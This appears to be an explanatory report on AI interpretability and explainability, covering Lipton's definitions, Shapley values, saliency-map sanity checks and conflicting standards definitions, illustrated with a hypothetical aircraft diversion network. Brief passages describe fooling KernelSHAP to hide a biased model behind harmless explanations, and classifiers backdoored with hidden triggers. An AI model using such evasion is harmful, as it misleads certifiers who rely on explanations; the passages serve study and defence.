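The small tree can fail on decomposability if its three questions concern "weather component 4", a number that an earlier program computed from dozens of measurements. Anyone can compare that number with a threshold and reach the right leaf without knowing what it represents. Under Lipton's definitions, the tree is then simulatable but not decomposable. It is therefore a counterexample to the scheme in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), which nests the three properties so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically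 transparent.

Later authors have also changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to the procedure by which a model generates its output, instead of the procedure that trains it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton's framework but treats algorithmic transparency as a matter of whether the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. The diversion network would meet that criterion once the supplier disclosed its weights, whereas Lipton says deep learning lacks algorithmic transparency because people don't understand how its training works.

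### When an interpretable type of model stops being interpretable

Lipton concludes that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable. A deep tree or a long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A certifier who demands a decision tree therefore gets little assurance unless they also limit the tree's size.

That limit has no universal value. Lipton concedes that a "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that the limits of human capacity keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Engineers who can follow a tree with 30 leaves may disagree about whether they can follow one with 100, but none will be able to follow one with 10,000. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable.

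Testing people can help set the cap on model size. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes measuring simulatability by whether a person can reproduce a model's output within a reasonable error and time, though it notes that no standard protocol exists. Its survey gave people formulas and multiple-choice questions about the results. To test decomposability, it also asked how a formula would behave as one variable changed. An applicant could give the certifier's engineers decision trees of increasing size and record where their answers start to go wrong. The limit would apply only to that audience and that amount of time, so a crew with two minutes to decide would start making mistakes with much smaller trees.

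A model can also become unreadable without getting larger if its inputs are heavily processed. Lipton observes that linear models often need such inputs to perform as well as deep networks, which work on nearly raw data. For example, engineers who replace runway length and wind speed with a few computed quantities may get a formula that is shorter and more accurate, but that no pilot or inspector can relate to conditions at an airport.

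Interpretability also depends on the reader's knowledge. Broniatowski disputes the idea that simple models are inherently interpretable, and discusses a model of pneumonia risk that graphs the effect of each factor separately. The model associated asthma with a lower risk. Anyone could read that from the graph, but it took medical knowledge to see that hospitals had treated patients with asthma so aggressively that they did better than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

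Broniatowski also cites an experiment in which people worked with a model that had only a few inputs. Seeing how the model worked did not make their own predictions more accurate, and may have made them worse at correcting its mistakes, because they had too much information. A readable structure can help people find errors, but the applicant still has to test whether they find them.

### How much of a network researchers can read

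Mechanistic interpretability might make it possible to understand a network without replacing it. This is difficult partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network to separate the first network's activity into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognizable, such as fog. They trace how the features affect one another, then test their account by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

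In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method of this kind on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in the successful cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks with most of their weights forced to zero, which left far fewer connections to trace. This let them isolate the small circuits behind simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching mark. Keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained a challenge.

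These results are far from a full description of a large network. The diversion network is much smaller, so a full account of it is more plausible, but the certifier would need evidence that the account was complete. An account that covered 90% of what the network does could still miss a tendency to recommend short runways in fog.

Even a complete account of the network would not make it intrinsically interpretable, because the engineers would be reading a separate document and the weights would be no easier to understand. Sparse training comes closer because it simplifies the network itself.

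The length of the account also matters. If it were a page of rules, the applicant could program those rules directly, discard the network and use the established methods for approving software. With thousands of rules, engineers could follow any one ranking but would not be able to understand the rules as a whole, as with the 10,000-leaf tree.

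## Explainable AI as a set of methods

An applicant who wants to keep the diversion network and still explain it will probably turn to tools from the research field of explainable AI (XAI), but using one of these tools doesn't show that a system is explainable. If a model is not interpretable by itself, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, count the system as explainable only when it comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. An interpretable explanation is unambiguous and compact. A faithful one is true to the model and complete, so that a reader could compute the output from it for a given input. The applicant's chart of influential inputs is compact, but it would fail this standard even if everything in it were true, because nobody could compute a ranking from it. ISO/IEC's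 2025 definition is less demanding because it doesn't require completeness.

### DARPA's programme

The term "explainable AI" is older than the programme best known for it. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes an "Explainable AI (XAI)" feature in a game for training US Army company commanders. After a mission, the player could click on a computer-controlled soldier and ask about the platoon's behaviour. Programmers had written the tasks that produced this behaviour, so an answer could in principle trace the steps from the player's order to the soldier's action.

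Learned systems have no such chain to read out. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, described this as a side effect of success in its August 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*: older systems could produce a trace of their reasoning but were expensive and brittle, while newer ones worked better but were harder to explain. The resulting programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of its software toolkit.

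In DARPA's explainable AI program, eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define explainable AI as AI systems that can explain their rationale to a user, characterize their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. This definition applies the term to systems that are already explainable, whereas Markus and colleagues apply it to a field that is still trying to achieve explainability. An applicant who writes "we used explainable AI" may therefore seem to report that their system is explainable when they are reporting only that they tried to make it so.

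Gunning and Aha write that the effectiveness of an explanation depends on how it helps people, so DARPA's programme needed experiments with users. The plan compared people who received full, partial or no explanations, along with a control group that used an ordinary system. The teams could measure whether users were satisfied, how well they understood and could predict the system, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

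*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by the programme's manager, Turek, reports that about 12,700 people took part in these studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging for safety. Turek gives no effect sizes.

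A study tested what radiologists had learned about an algorithm that detected collapsed lungs. After seeing examples chosen to teach them how it did this, they could predict the algorithm's answer better than the patient's actual condition, which suggests they had learned something about the algorithm and not only about lungs.

### Four kinds of method

In TS 6254, ISO/IEC sort methods by their technical approach.

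| Class | Some of the methods in it | Example for the diversion aid |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Error analysis, special test sets, ablation (removing something to see what changes) | Count how often the network recommends a short runway in fog |
| Post hoc methods | Local and global explanations of a trained model | Calculate how much weather and fuel contributed to one score |
| Inherently interpretable components | Legible models, meaningful models, models with explicit knowledge | Replace all or part of the network with the points table |
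| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Multi-step processing, richer inputs and outputs, rationales generated alongside the output | Make the network estimate the crosswind first, then rank the airports |

DARPA's call proposed three strategies, each of which resembles one of these classes. "Model induction" meant experimenting with a finished model to infer a simpler, approximate one, a post hoc method. "Interpretable models" needed no added explanation, and "deep explanation" meant changing a neural network's design or training to make it easier to explain. None of the three corresponds to empirical analysis, the class most familiar to a certifier because it resembles ordinary testing.

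*UNMASK* (2026) gives an example of empirical analysis for programs that classify text. The method tests whether a program relies on a superficial cue, such as a particular word, using texts that contain the cue but whose correct label differs from the one usually associated with it. If the program predicts the associated label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, it may be relying on the cue.

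Engineers could do the same with the diversion network's suspected preference for busy airports, which it might recognize by their number of runways. They would collect airports that were the wrong choice on the day. Suppose the network recommended 30% of those with several runways and 5% of those with only one. The gap would suggest that the network relies on the number of runways but wouldn't prove it, because airports with several runways also tend to have longer ones, and the network could be responding to length. *UNMASK* uses the comparison only as a first screen, before a more demanding test with altered examples. The engineers would likewise have to test the network on examples in which they had changed only the number of runways.

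For a certifier, the classes differ mainly in how the explanation relates to the model. The points table is its own explanation, so there can be no mismatch between the two, whereas a post hoc explanation is separate from the network and may describe it incorrectly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that although post hoc methods can succeed, nothing guarantees that they will, because standard training rewards correct predictions without tying them to anything a person could read as a reason.

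Changing a network's architecture can make its output depend on its explanation, but engineers have to check that it does. If the network estimates the crosswind and then ranks airports using only that estimate and the fuel figures, the estimate affects the ranking. But if it generates a sentence about the crosswind as an extra output, the ranking may not depend on that sentence. Similarly, a language model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it writes out beforehand.

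### One explanation worked through

The Shapley value is a post hoc method that divides a model's score among its inputs. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together.

Suppose the diversion network gives the farther airport a score of 0.9 when given both the weather and the fuel figures. With neither, it would give 0.1, with weather alone 0.5, and with fuel alone 0.2. The two inputs together raise the score by 0.8, and the question is how much of that increase to credit to each.

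The answer depends on which input comes first. Weather raises the score by 0.4 if it comes first (from 0.1 to 0.5) and by 0.7 if it comes after fuel (from 0.2 to 0.9). The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. For an input *i*, the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only the inputs in *S*. The bracket is the amount that *i* adds to the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs there are two orders, so each fraction is one half:

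$$\phi_{\text{weather}}=\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5-0.1)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0.2)=0.55$$

$$\phi_{\text{fuel}}=\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2-0.1)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0.5)=0.25$$

The two values add up to 0.8, the whole increase to be explained. Shapley values always have this property, which is called completeness. It differs from the completeness that Markus and colleagues require, because these two numbers are not enough to compute the score for another flight.

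The calculation soon becomes impractical because 20 inputs can form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the values. KernelSHAP, a common tool, fits the values to the scores for various groups of inputs using weighted least squares, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes.

The network cannot run with an input missing, so to calculate an output "without fuel", KernelSHAP replaces the fuel figure with values from a background dataset, such as the fuel figures from other flights. A different set of flights could produce different attributions. The substitution can also create combinations that rarely or never occur, such as thick fog in a gale. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by making a model behave well on unnatural inputs and badly on real ones. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites research in which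 an adversary could hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations in this way.

### Different models with the same explanation

Even exact Shapley values leave out much of what a model does. Suppose a second model starts with a score of 0.1 and adds 0.55 for the weather and 0.25 for the fuel.

| | Diversion network | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no inputs | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score with weather alone | 0.5 | 0.65 |
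| Score with fuel alone | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Score with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of weather | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Shapley value of fuel | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two models get identical explanations but work differently. In the network, weather alone adds 0.4 and fuel alone adds 0.1, so the other 0.3 comes from their combination. The formula divides that 0.3 equally between weather and fuel, so the chart doesn't show that they interact.

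This could matter if the fuel figures become unavailable in flight. Suppose another airport scores 0.6 with or without them. The network's score for the farther airport falls to 0.5, so its recommendation changes, but the additive model's score falls only to 0.65, so its recommendation doesn't. An engineer who knew only the values 0.55 and 0.25 could not have predicted either outcome.

Infinitely many other models would have these Shapley values, including any that scores 0.1 with neither input, 0.9 with both, and 0.3 more with weather alone than with fuel alone. Engineers could also report how each pair of inputs interacts, but 20 inputs form 190 pairs, and larger groups can interact too.

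Conversely, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that make the same predictions can have different SHAP attributions, depending on the type of model. Both explanations may be correct, because different models can reach the same answer in different ways. So if the applicant replaced the network with a decision tree that gave the same test results, the network's charts would not be valid for the tree.

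### What happens when the network knows nothing

The Shapley example assumes that the tool reports its values correctly. Researchers have also tested whether some explanations depend on the model at all. Many of these tests concern saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly affected the output. The diversion network doesn't use images, but a camera system that looks for runways would.

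Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. At each step they compared the new saliency map with the original.

The simplest method, which measures how much the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed, as did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

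In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorize them. These networks got over 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as though the network had learned what a zero looks like.

Some methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers. The map's positive and negative values lost their relation to the original almost at once, but a person looking at the picture could easily have missed this.

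A method that fails these tests cannot help engineers debug a network. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method can help. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, because the pattern would change with the weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the result of the randomization test. On tasks designed to remove this distortion, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the simple method that had passed in 2018. The result also depends on how the maps are compared. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map kept a similarity of 0.963 out of 1 after randomization, but the most highlighted tenth of the image overlapped with the original by only 0.109, about what chance would produce.

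*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still includes the randomization test, along with later variants. Some newer methods do badly on it. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a method called SplitLRP produced almost the same maps before and after the weights in the last three layers of an image classifier were randomized (rank correlation of about 1.00). An applicant who submits saliency maps should therefore report how the tool performed on this test, and state the task and similarity measure used.

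### When methods disagree

An applicant can usually choose among several tools, which often produce different explanations. One such tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients often produced conflicting explanations on four real-world datasets. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites research finding that practitioners tend to settle such conflicts with improvised rules of thumb.

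Two tools can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Suppose the crosswind at an airport is so far above the limit that the network already gives the airport its lowest score. One knot more or less would not change the score, so a method based on tiny changes would rate the crosswind as unimportant. A Shapley calculation that substitutes ordinary winds from other flights would rate it as very important. Both ratings are correct, but an applicant who reports only one can choose whichever looks better, so a certifier should require the applicant to choose the method before seeing the results.

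Agreement with human experts is a poor way to choose between explanation tools. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* also cites a study of chest X-rays in which seven saliency methods all did significantly worse than radiologists at locating disease. That is a good reason not to use saliency maps to show doctors where a disease is, but it doesn't show that the maps misrepresent the model, which may have relied on the wrong part of the image. If a network diagnosed pneumonia from a hospital's marker in the corner of the image, a faithful map would highlight the marker, and a radiologist would call the map wrong.

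Results for one network may also not hold for another. In another study the paper cites, the saliency method that was most repeatable on one image classifier performed differently on a second. An applicant would therefore need evidence that the tool works on the network being approved.

### Measuring faithfulness

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that researchers' numerical measures of faithfulness are not equivalent. One measure, comprehensiveness, removes the inputs that the explanation rates highest and records how far the model's score drops. A large drop suggests that the explanation identified the inputs that mattered. Another measure, sufficiency, keeps only those inputs, so a small drop is better.

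These measures give conflicting results for the two diversion models, even though the explanation is the same for both. Removing the weather lowers the network's score by 0.7 and the additive model's by 0.55, so the explanation appears more faithful to the network. Keeping only the weather lowers the network's score by 0.4 and the additive model's by 0.25, so the explanation appears more faithful to the additive model.

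Another measure checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the score. Shapley values always pass, and here 0.55 and 0.25 add up to 0.8. But an explanation that gave 0.8 to fuel and nothing to weather would also pass. An applicant could report a perfect result for "faithfulness" with an explanation that ranked the inputs in the wrong order.

A more informative test is to change something in the model and see whether the effect matches the explanation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies this test to 116 features of a language model, the kind that mechanistic interpretability researchers extract. It compares each feature's SHAP value with the measured effect of strengthening or weakening that feature.

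SHAP was moderately good at identifying which features had large effects. The correlation was 0.26 with a linear model and 0.28 with a small neural network, where 1 is perfect agreement. SHAP did not reliably show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. With the linear model, its correlation for direction was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, whereas reading the model's own weights gave 0.41.

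Part of the mismatch may come from the experiment. SHAP's values described the last token (the last piece of text the model had read), and agreement was better when the study changed the features only at that token than when it changed them throughout the text. Features inside a language model are also very different from the wind and fuel figures of the diversion network. The result is therefore a reason to test SHAP's direction on the diversion network, but it doesn't justify assuming that it fails there too.

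### Finding faults

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarizes the critics' case. They argue that post hoc explanations are rationalizations that give users a false sense of understanding, and that a map of important pixels does not show how those pixels affected the result. The tests above support much of this, but the tools can still help find faults in a model before it enters service.

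Explainable AI methods have already found serious faults in models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes an image classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital. Such models can achieve high accuracy on ordinary tests because the test images often contain the same misleading clues as the training images. Tests could miss the diversion network's preference for busy airports in the same way if most of the test cases took place in clear weather.

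The evidence for this success includes controlled experiments as well as anecdotes. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) built sets of recordings with and without misleading associations, so they knew which faults there were to find. Their method picks out the sounds that explain a classifier's decisions, has AI models describe them, and looks for recurring descriptions. It reliably revealed learned shortcuts, such as using laughter to detect applause.

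DARPA's programme had similar success with classifiers sabotaged during training so that a hidden trigger in an image would cause a wrong answer. Turek reports that a person with an explanation tool outperformed the automated detection systems available in September 2020.

Explanations can also help repair models. Delzer and Bender compared three repair methods that use explanation techniques with two established ones that don't, on tasks with little data and very strong misleading associations. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent one generates altered examples that would change the model's decision and uses them to add training data in which the misleading clue no longer works.

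But all the methods except that one needed labels showing which examples contained the misleading clue. People often cannot supply these labels, and the study's automated tool for producing them struggled with complex features and very rare cases. The defence of post hoc explanations also cites a 2022 study which found that explanations may fail to reveal misleading clues.

Even when an explanation method is good at finding faults, a result that shows none is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. Suppose a chart suggests that the diversion network favours airports with many runways, even in fog. Engineers can change the number of runways in otherwise identical cases and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, they have found a fault, whether or not the chart was faithful. If the chart shows nothing unusual, they don't know which input to change, so they can't run a similar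 test.

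## Why standards and practitioners use the words differently

The applicant and the certifier have to agree on what a requirement's words mean before an explanation tool can help the applicant meet that requirement. The table below compares the definitions they are most likely to encounter.

IEEE, an engineering association, has a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives its draft definitions. IEEE published the final version as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), also known as IEEE 7001-2021. The medical-device regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada issued joint principles on transparency in 2024. The practitioners' usage comes from a comment posted under the AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency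 and explainability*, and resembles Rudin's.

| Body | Term | What has the property | What is explained | To whom | Must people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC (TS 6254) | Explainability | System | "Reasons for the system's behaviour" | "A given human audience" | They must be able to |
| NIST | Explainability | A "representation" of the system | Its "mechanisms" | Nobody named | No |
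| NIST | Interpretability | Output | Its "meaning" for the system's purpose | Nobody named | Implied |
| EASA | Explainability | System | How it produces its results | The person concerned, such as a pilot or an engineer | The information must be understandable |
| IEEE 7001 (draft) | Explainability | System | "Internal state and decision-making processes" | "Non-expert stakeholders" | No, but they must have access |
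| US, UK and Canadian medical-device regulators | Explainability | The device's logic | How it reached an output | Any person | They must be able to |
| Practitioners | Interpretability | Model | Its "inner working mechanisms" | Experts in the subject | Yes |
| Practitioners | Explainability | A second algorithm, added to a black-box model | What the model has learned | Experts in the subject | Not stated |

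If the engineer who built the diversion network is the only person who can give the reason for a ranking, the aid is explainable in ISO/IEC's sense and perhaps in the medical regulators' sense. It is not explainable in IEEE's draft sense, because she is an expert.

Broader comparisons have found similar disagreement. Nannini and colleagues list 45 policy documents and standards from the EU, the US, the UK and international bodies. Most of these do not clearly define explainability or connect its purpose to the people who need it. In *The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues (2023) surveyed ethics guidelines, laws and standards (they do not say how many) and found no common vocabulary, although they thought the standards bodies were getting closer to one. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues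 compared seven documents on 24 criteria and found that no two had fully compatible conceptions of transparency.

### Each field brought its own words

According to Nannini and colleagues, machine learning researchers mostly develop explanation methods and are concerned with whether an explanation accurately reflects the model. Researchers in human-computer interaction study what people do with explanations. For example, a developer may want one to find a bug, while someone harmed by a decision may want one to contest it. The two fields can therefore disagree about whether an explanation is good.

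Other fields add further meanings. Graziani and colleagues invited 18 experts to a discussion in 2021 and worked out definitions across eight disciplines, including law, ethics, cognitive psychology and healthcare. In their example, an engineer asked how transparent a car is would think of the pistons and how the parts work together, while a legislator would think of what the driver learns about starting, stopping and steering. In mathematical logic, "interpretability" has a much older meaning: the possibility of translating one formal theory into another so that every theorem remains valid.

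The definitions in the table partly reflect these origins. NIST's distinction, for example, goes back to a psychological theory of memory. But differences between fields cannot be the whole cause, because machine learning researchers also disagree among themselves. Graziani and colleagues tabulated definitions from 16 technical papers and found conflicts over "interpretable", "explainable", "transparent" and "intelligible". None of those papers covered how policymakers, regulators, philosophers or sociologists use the words.

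### Ordinary English does not separate them

The everyday meanings of "interpret" and "explain" overlap so much that a writer who needs two technical terms can assign them either way round. Graziani and colleagues trace both words to Latin verbs that could mean to expose or illustrate. The verb behind "interpret" could also mean to explain or translate, and the verb behind "explain" could also mean to clarify. Rudin and NIST gave the English words nearly opposite technical meanings, and both uses are consistent with ordinary English.

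Even careful definitions of the two words can be very close. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines interpretability as a system's ability "to provide meaning in understandable terms to a human", and explainability as its ability to provide information that helps a human understand a system. A message on a cockpit display that did one would usually do the other.

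Replacing the word does not help much either. During negotiations on the EU's AI Act, the Council, which represents the member governments, proposed changing "interpret" to "understand", but Schneeberger and colleagues considered the new verb equally vague.

### Committees negotiate wording and reuse old text

An AI Standards Hub workshop in January 2023 shows how a definition takes shape. The Hub, a British initiative led by the Alan Turing Institute, the National Physical Laboratory and BSI, brought together people from industry, government, civil society and academia to discuss two early ISO/IEC drafts, one on transparency and one on explainability. According to Nannini and colleagues, 20 selected experts attended.

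They agreed on one definition of interpretability and two of explainability. Interpretability was how easily a stakeholder can comprehend, among other things, "the reasons for the system's behavior". Explainability in the "policy" sense was the ability to give people useful explanatory information beyond the system's results, such as documentation or even basic training in algorithms. In the "algorithms" sense, it was the system's capability "to correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior".

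The participants also debated whether transparency requires "faithful" or "truthful" information, and settled on "faithful". In the online discussion that followed, one contributor argued that "truthful" sets a higher standard because it requires the provider to reveal the facts, not just represent something honestly. Adam Leon Smith, one of the two standards experts who had guided the workshop, changed the word to "truthful" for the time being. The contributor who preferred "truthful" also recalled little discussion of the labels "policy" and "algorithms". Another contributor wanted to call a model interpretable only if subject experts could fairly easily predict its output for any given input. Smith expected the committee's experts to object that this doesn't hold in all cases.

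The published definition of explainability in TS 6254 is closest to what the workshop called interpretability, since both depend on a person understanding the reasons for the system's behaviour. The published definition omits the word "correctly" and doesn't require the system to produce the reasons itself. It also excludes training courses, which the "policy" sense allowed. The workshop only advised the committee, so its members were not responsible for the final text. But within about two years, people working on the same document had used both "interpretability" and "explainability" for nearly the same idea.

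Committees also save effort by borrowing definitions from earlier standards. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) adopts the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) and refers to that standard for its account of transparency. It takes "attestation" from a 2020 standard on conformity assessment and "carbon footprint" from one on environmental management, and marks both definitions as modified. Borrowing keeps documents consistent as long as the old definition is good, but it also preserves definitions that a committee might not write today, and small modifications add up when one committee borrows from another.

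Nannini and colleagues found two IEEE groups working on explainable AI, one on a guide and the other on a standard for deciding whether a system counts as explainable. They attribute some of the ambiguity in official documents to this kind of poor coordination.

Schneeberger and colleagues add that few scientists take part in standardization, and they warn that large companies could lobby for definitions that suit them. They give no example of a company that changed a definition of explainability by lobbying.

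### Laws came before settled terms

Legislators have had to choose words while researchers were still arguing about them. The EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to information about "the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Schneeberger and colleagues report that some scholars read this as a local explanation of the decision about one person, and others as a global explanation of the system. In March 2023 an adviser to the EU's highest court wrote that people should receive general information about the factors and their aggregate weighting, which suggests a global explanation. The same opinion also called for the reasons that led to "a certain result", which suggests a local one.

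Other EU laws use different terms. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose the "main parameters" that determine who sees an advertisement and, where applicable, how to change them. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required that users be able to "interpret" a system's output, but did not define "interpret". ISO/IEC published their AI vocabulary a year later and did not publish TS 6254 until 2025.

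Legislators have good reason to write abstractly, since they cannot amend a law whenever a new technique appears, so they leave the detail to standards. In the EU, a system is presumed to meet a legal requirement if its provider follows the corresponding harmonised standard, which is one developed at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's official journal. A standards committee may therefore have to define in technical terms a word that politicians have already chosen. This helps explain why ISO/IEC made "explainability" an umbrella term in TS 6254.

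### Each body writes for different readers

Genovesi's team chose seven documents that matter in Europe: the AI Act, ethics guidelines from an EU expert group, an OECD framework, ISO/IEC 22989, IEEE 7000 (a standard on ethics in system design) and two German guides. At least two researchers rated each document, and at least five helped settle any disputed rating. The ratings still required judgement, because some documents never define transparency and a reader has to infer its meaning from the measures they propose.

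All seven documents accept that different audiences need different information, but they don't name the same audiences. Genovesi and colleagues report that all seven include end users, while only four explicitly mention organizations that test or audit AI. Only the AI Act and one of the German guides deal specifically with regulators and public authorities. A certifier who takes a definition from one of the other documents may be using one written for a different audience.

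Timing also explains some of the disagreement. The documents date from 2019 to 2024, and most were finished before large language models became widespread. The AI Act, the latest of the seven, is the only one to address a company that builds its product on another company's general-purpose model.

A shared dictionary would remove much of the confusion that comes from separate research fields, overlapping English words and uncoordinated committees, but audiences would still differ in what they need to know. A pilot choosing an airport, for example, needs different information from an investigator reconstructing a crash.

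### Transparency without explainability

The ISO/IEC transparency standard sorts the relevant information about a system into four levels: the system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets. The entries include labour practices, computing hardware and the origin of the training data.

Suppose the supplier of the diversion aid completes every entry and also discloses all the network's weights. The certifier learns where the records of past diversions came from, how the engineers trained the network and how often it errs in fog. The aid is now highly transparent, but when it ranks the farther airport first, nobody can explain why.

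A rival supplier might disclose none of this but provide a display that names, for each ranking, a factor that actually affected it. If tests show that pilots understand the display, the rival's aid is explainable to them. But the certifier cannot find out that the training data contained no winter flights.

IEEE's draft ties the two properties more closely. Winfield and colleagues define transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior", and meaningful to the recipient. They define explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can access. The earlier crosswind message, which TS 6254 could accept as a justification, would not meet this definition because the crosswind did not influence the ranking.

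Under IEEE's definitions, the rival's aid is transparent to the extent that it is explainable. The standard's scores can still show what is wrong with it, because transparency is scored separately for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Scores run from 0 to 5, and each level above 0 has a requirement that the system either demonstrably meets or does not. The rival's aid might score well for users but get 0 for certifiers.

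Winfield and colleagues give examples of what users and certifiers might need. A care robot could answer when its user asks, "why did you do that?" At a higher level, it could also answer questions about what it would do if the user fell. For certifiers, the lowest level calls for a technical specification and evidence of how the manufacturer verified and validated the system. Higher levels may call for source code, everything needed to repeat the tests and, for a learned system, details of the training data.

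The drafters set level 1 at what people can expect of a well-designed system today. Each higher level is harder to meet, and some depended on research still under way in 2021. A low score may therefore reflect the limits of the state of the art rather than carelessness by the manufacturer.

### Whether one vocabulary is possible

The practical argument for a single vocabulary is that vague terms favour whoever has to comply with them. Nannini and colleagues warn that a provider with little interest in explainability may choose the easiest version of it, or explain only the parts of a system that look good. Genovesi and colleagues consider exact definitions essential for turning the AI Act into concrete requirements.

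Schneeberger and colleagues propose a vote on definitions. Organizers would collect the main definitions from influential papers and reviews, then ask their authors and people registered at major conferences to rate each one for precision, clarity and comprehensiveness. They would share the combined ratings with the voters and repeat the process until opinions converged. Researchers could then present a united position to lawmakers and standards committees. But most of the voters would be people who study explainable AI, so the result would show which definition researchers prefer, not whether a pilot or a certifier could use it.

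A second proposal is a definition broad enough for every field. Graziani and colleagues count an AI system as interpretable if someone can translate its workings and outcomes into understandable language "without affecting the validity of the system". They then relax this to allow approximations that preserve validity as far as possible. A chart that roughly describes the diversion network would not make the network interpretable under the strict version, but it might under the relaxed one. The old dispute over post hoc explanations therefore becomes a dispute over how much approximation to allow.

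Leue and colleagues made the most recent attempt at a definition in August 2026, by merging four earlier ones. In their first version, an explanation is information that helps a representative member of a target group understand something in a given context, with a given goal. The system that provides the explanation may differ from the system being explained, as when a phone app shows someone why a coffee machine rejected an order.

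They then add that the information must be "provably correct" and that its contribution to understanding must be measurable. They concede that something can be an explanation without meeting these conditions, but argue that false explanations are undesirable. They support the addition with an analysis of the literature and two invented traffic scenarios. They also acknowledge that models of a system's surroundings idealize the world and are hard to make completely correct.

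The stricter definition, under which an explanation must be correct, would be awkward for a certifier. A plausible but false message on the cockpit display would not count as an explanation, so the certifier would need another name for the messages being tested. It is simpler to accept that explanations can be wrong and to require evidence that a particular one is right.

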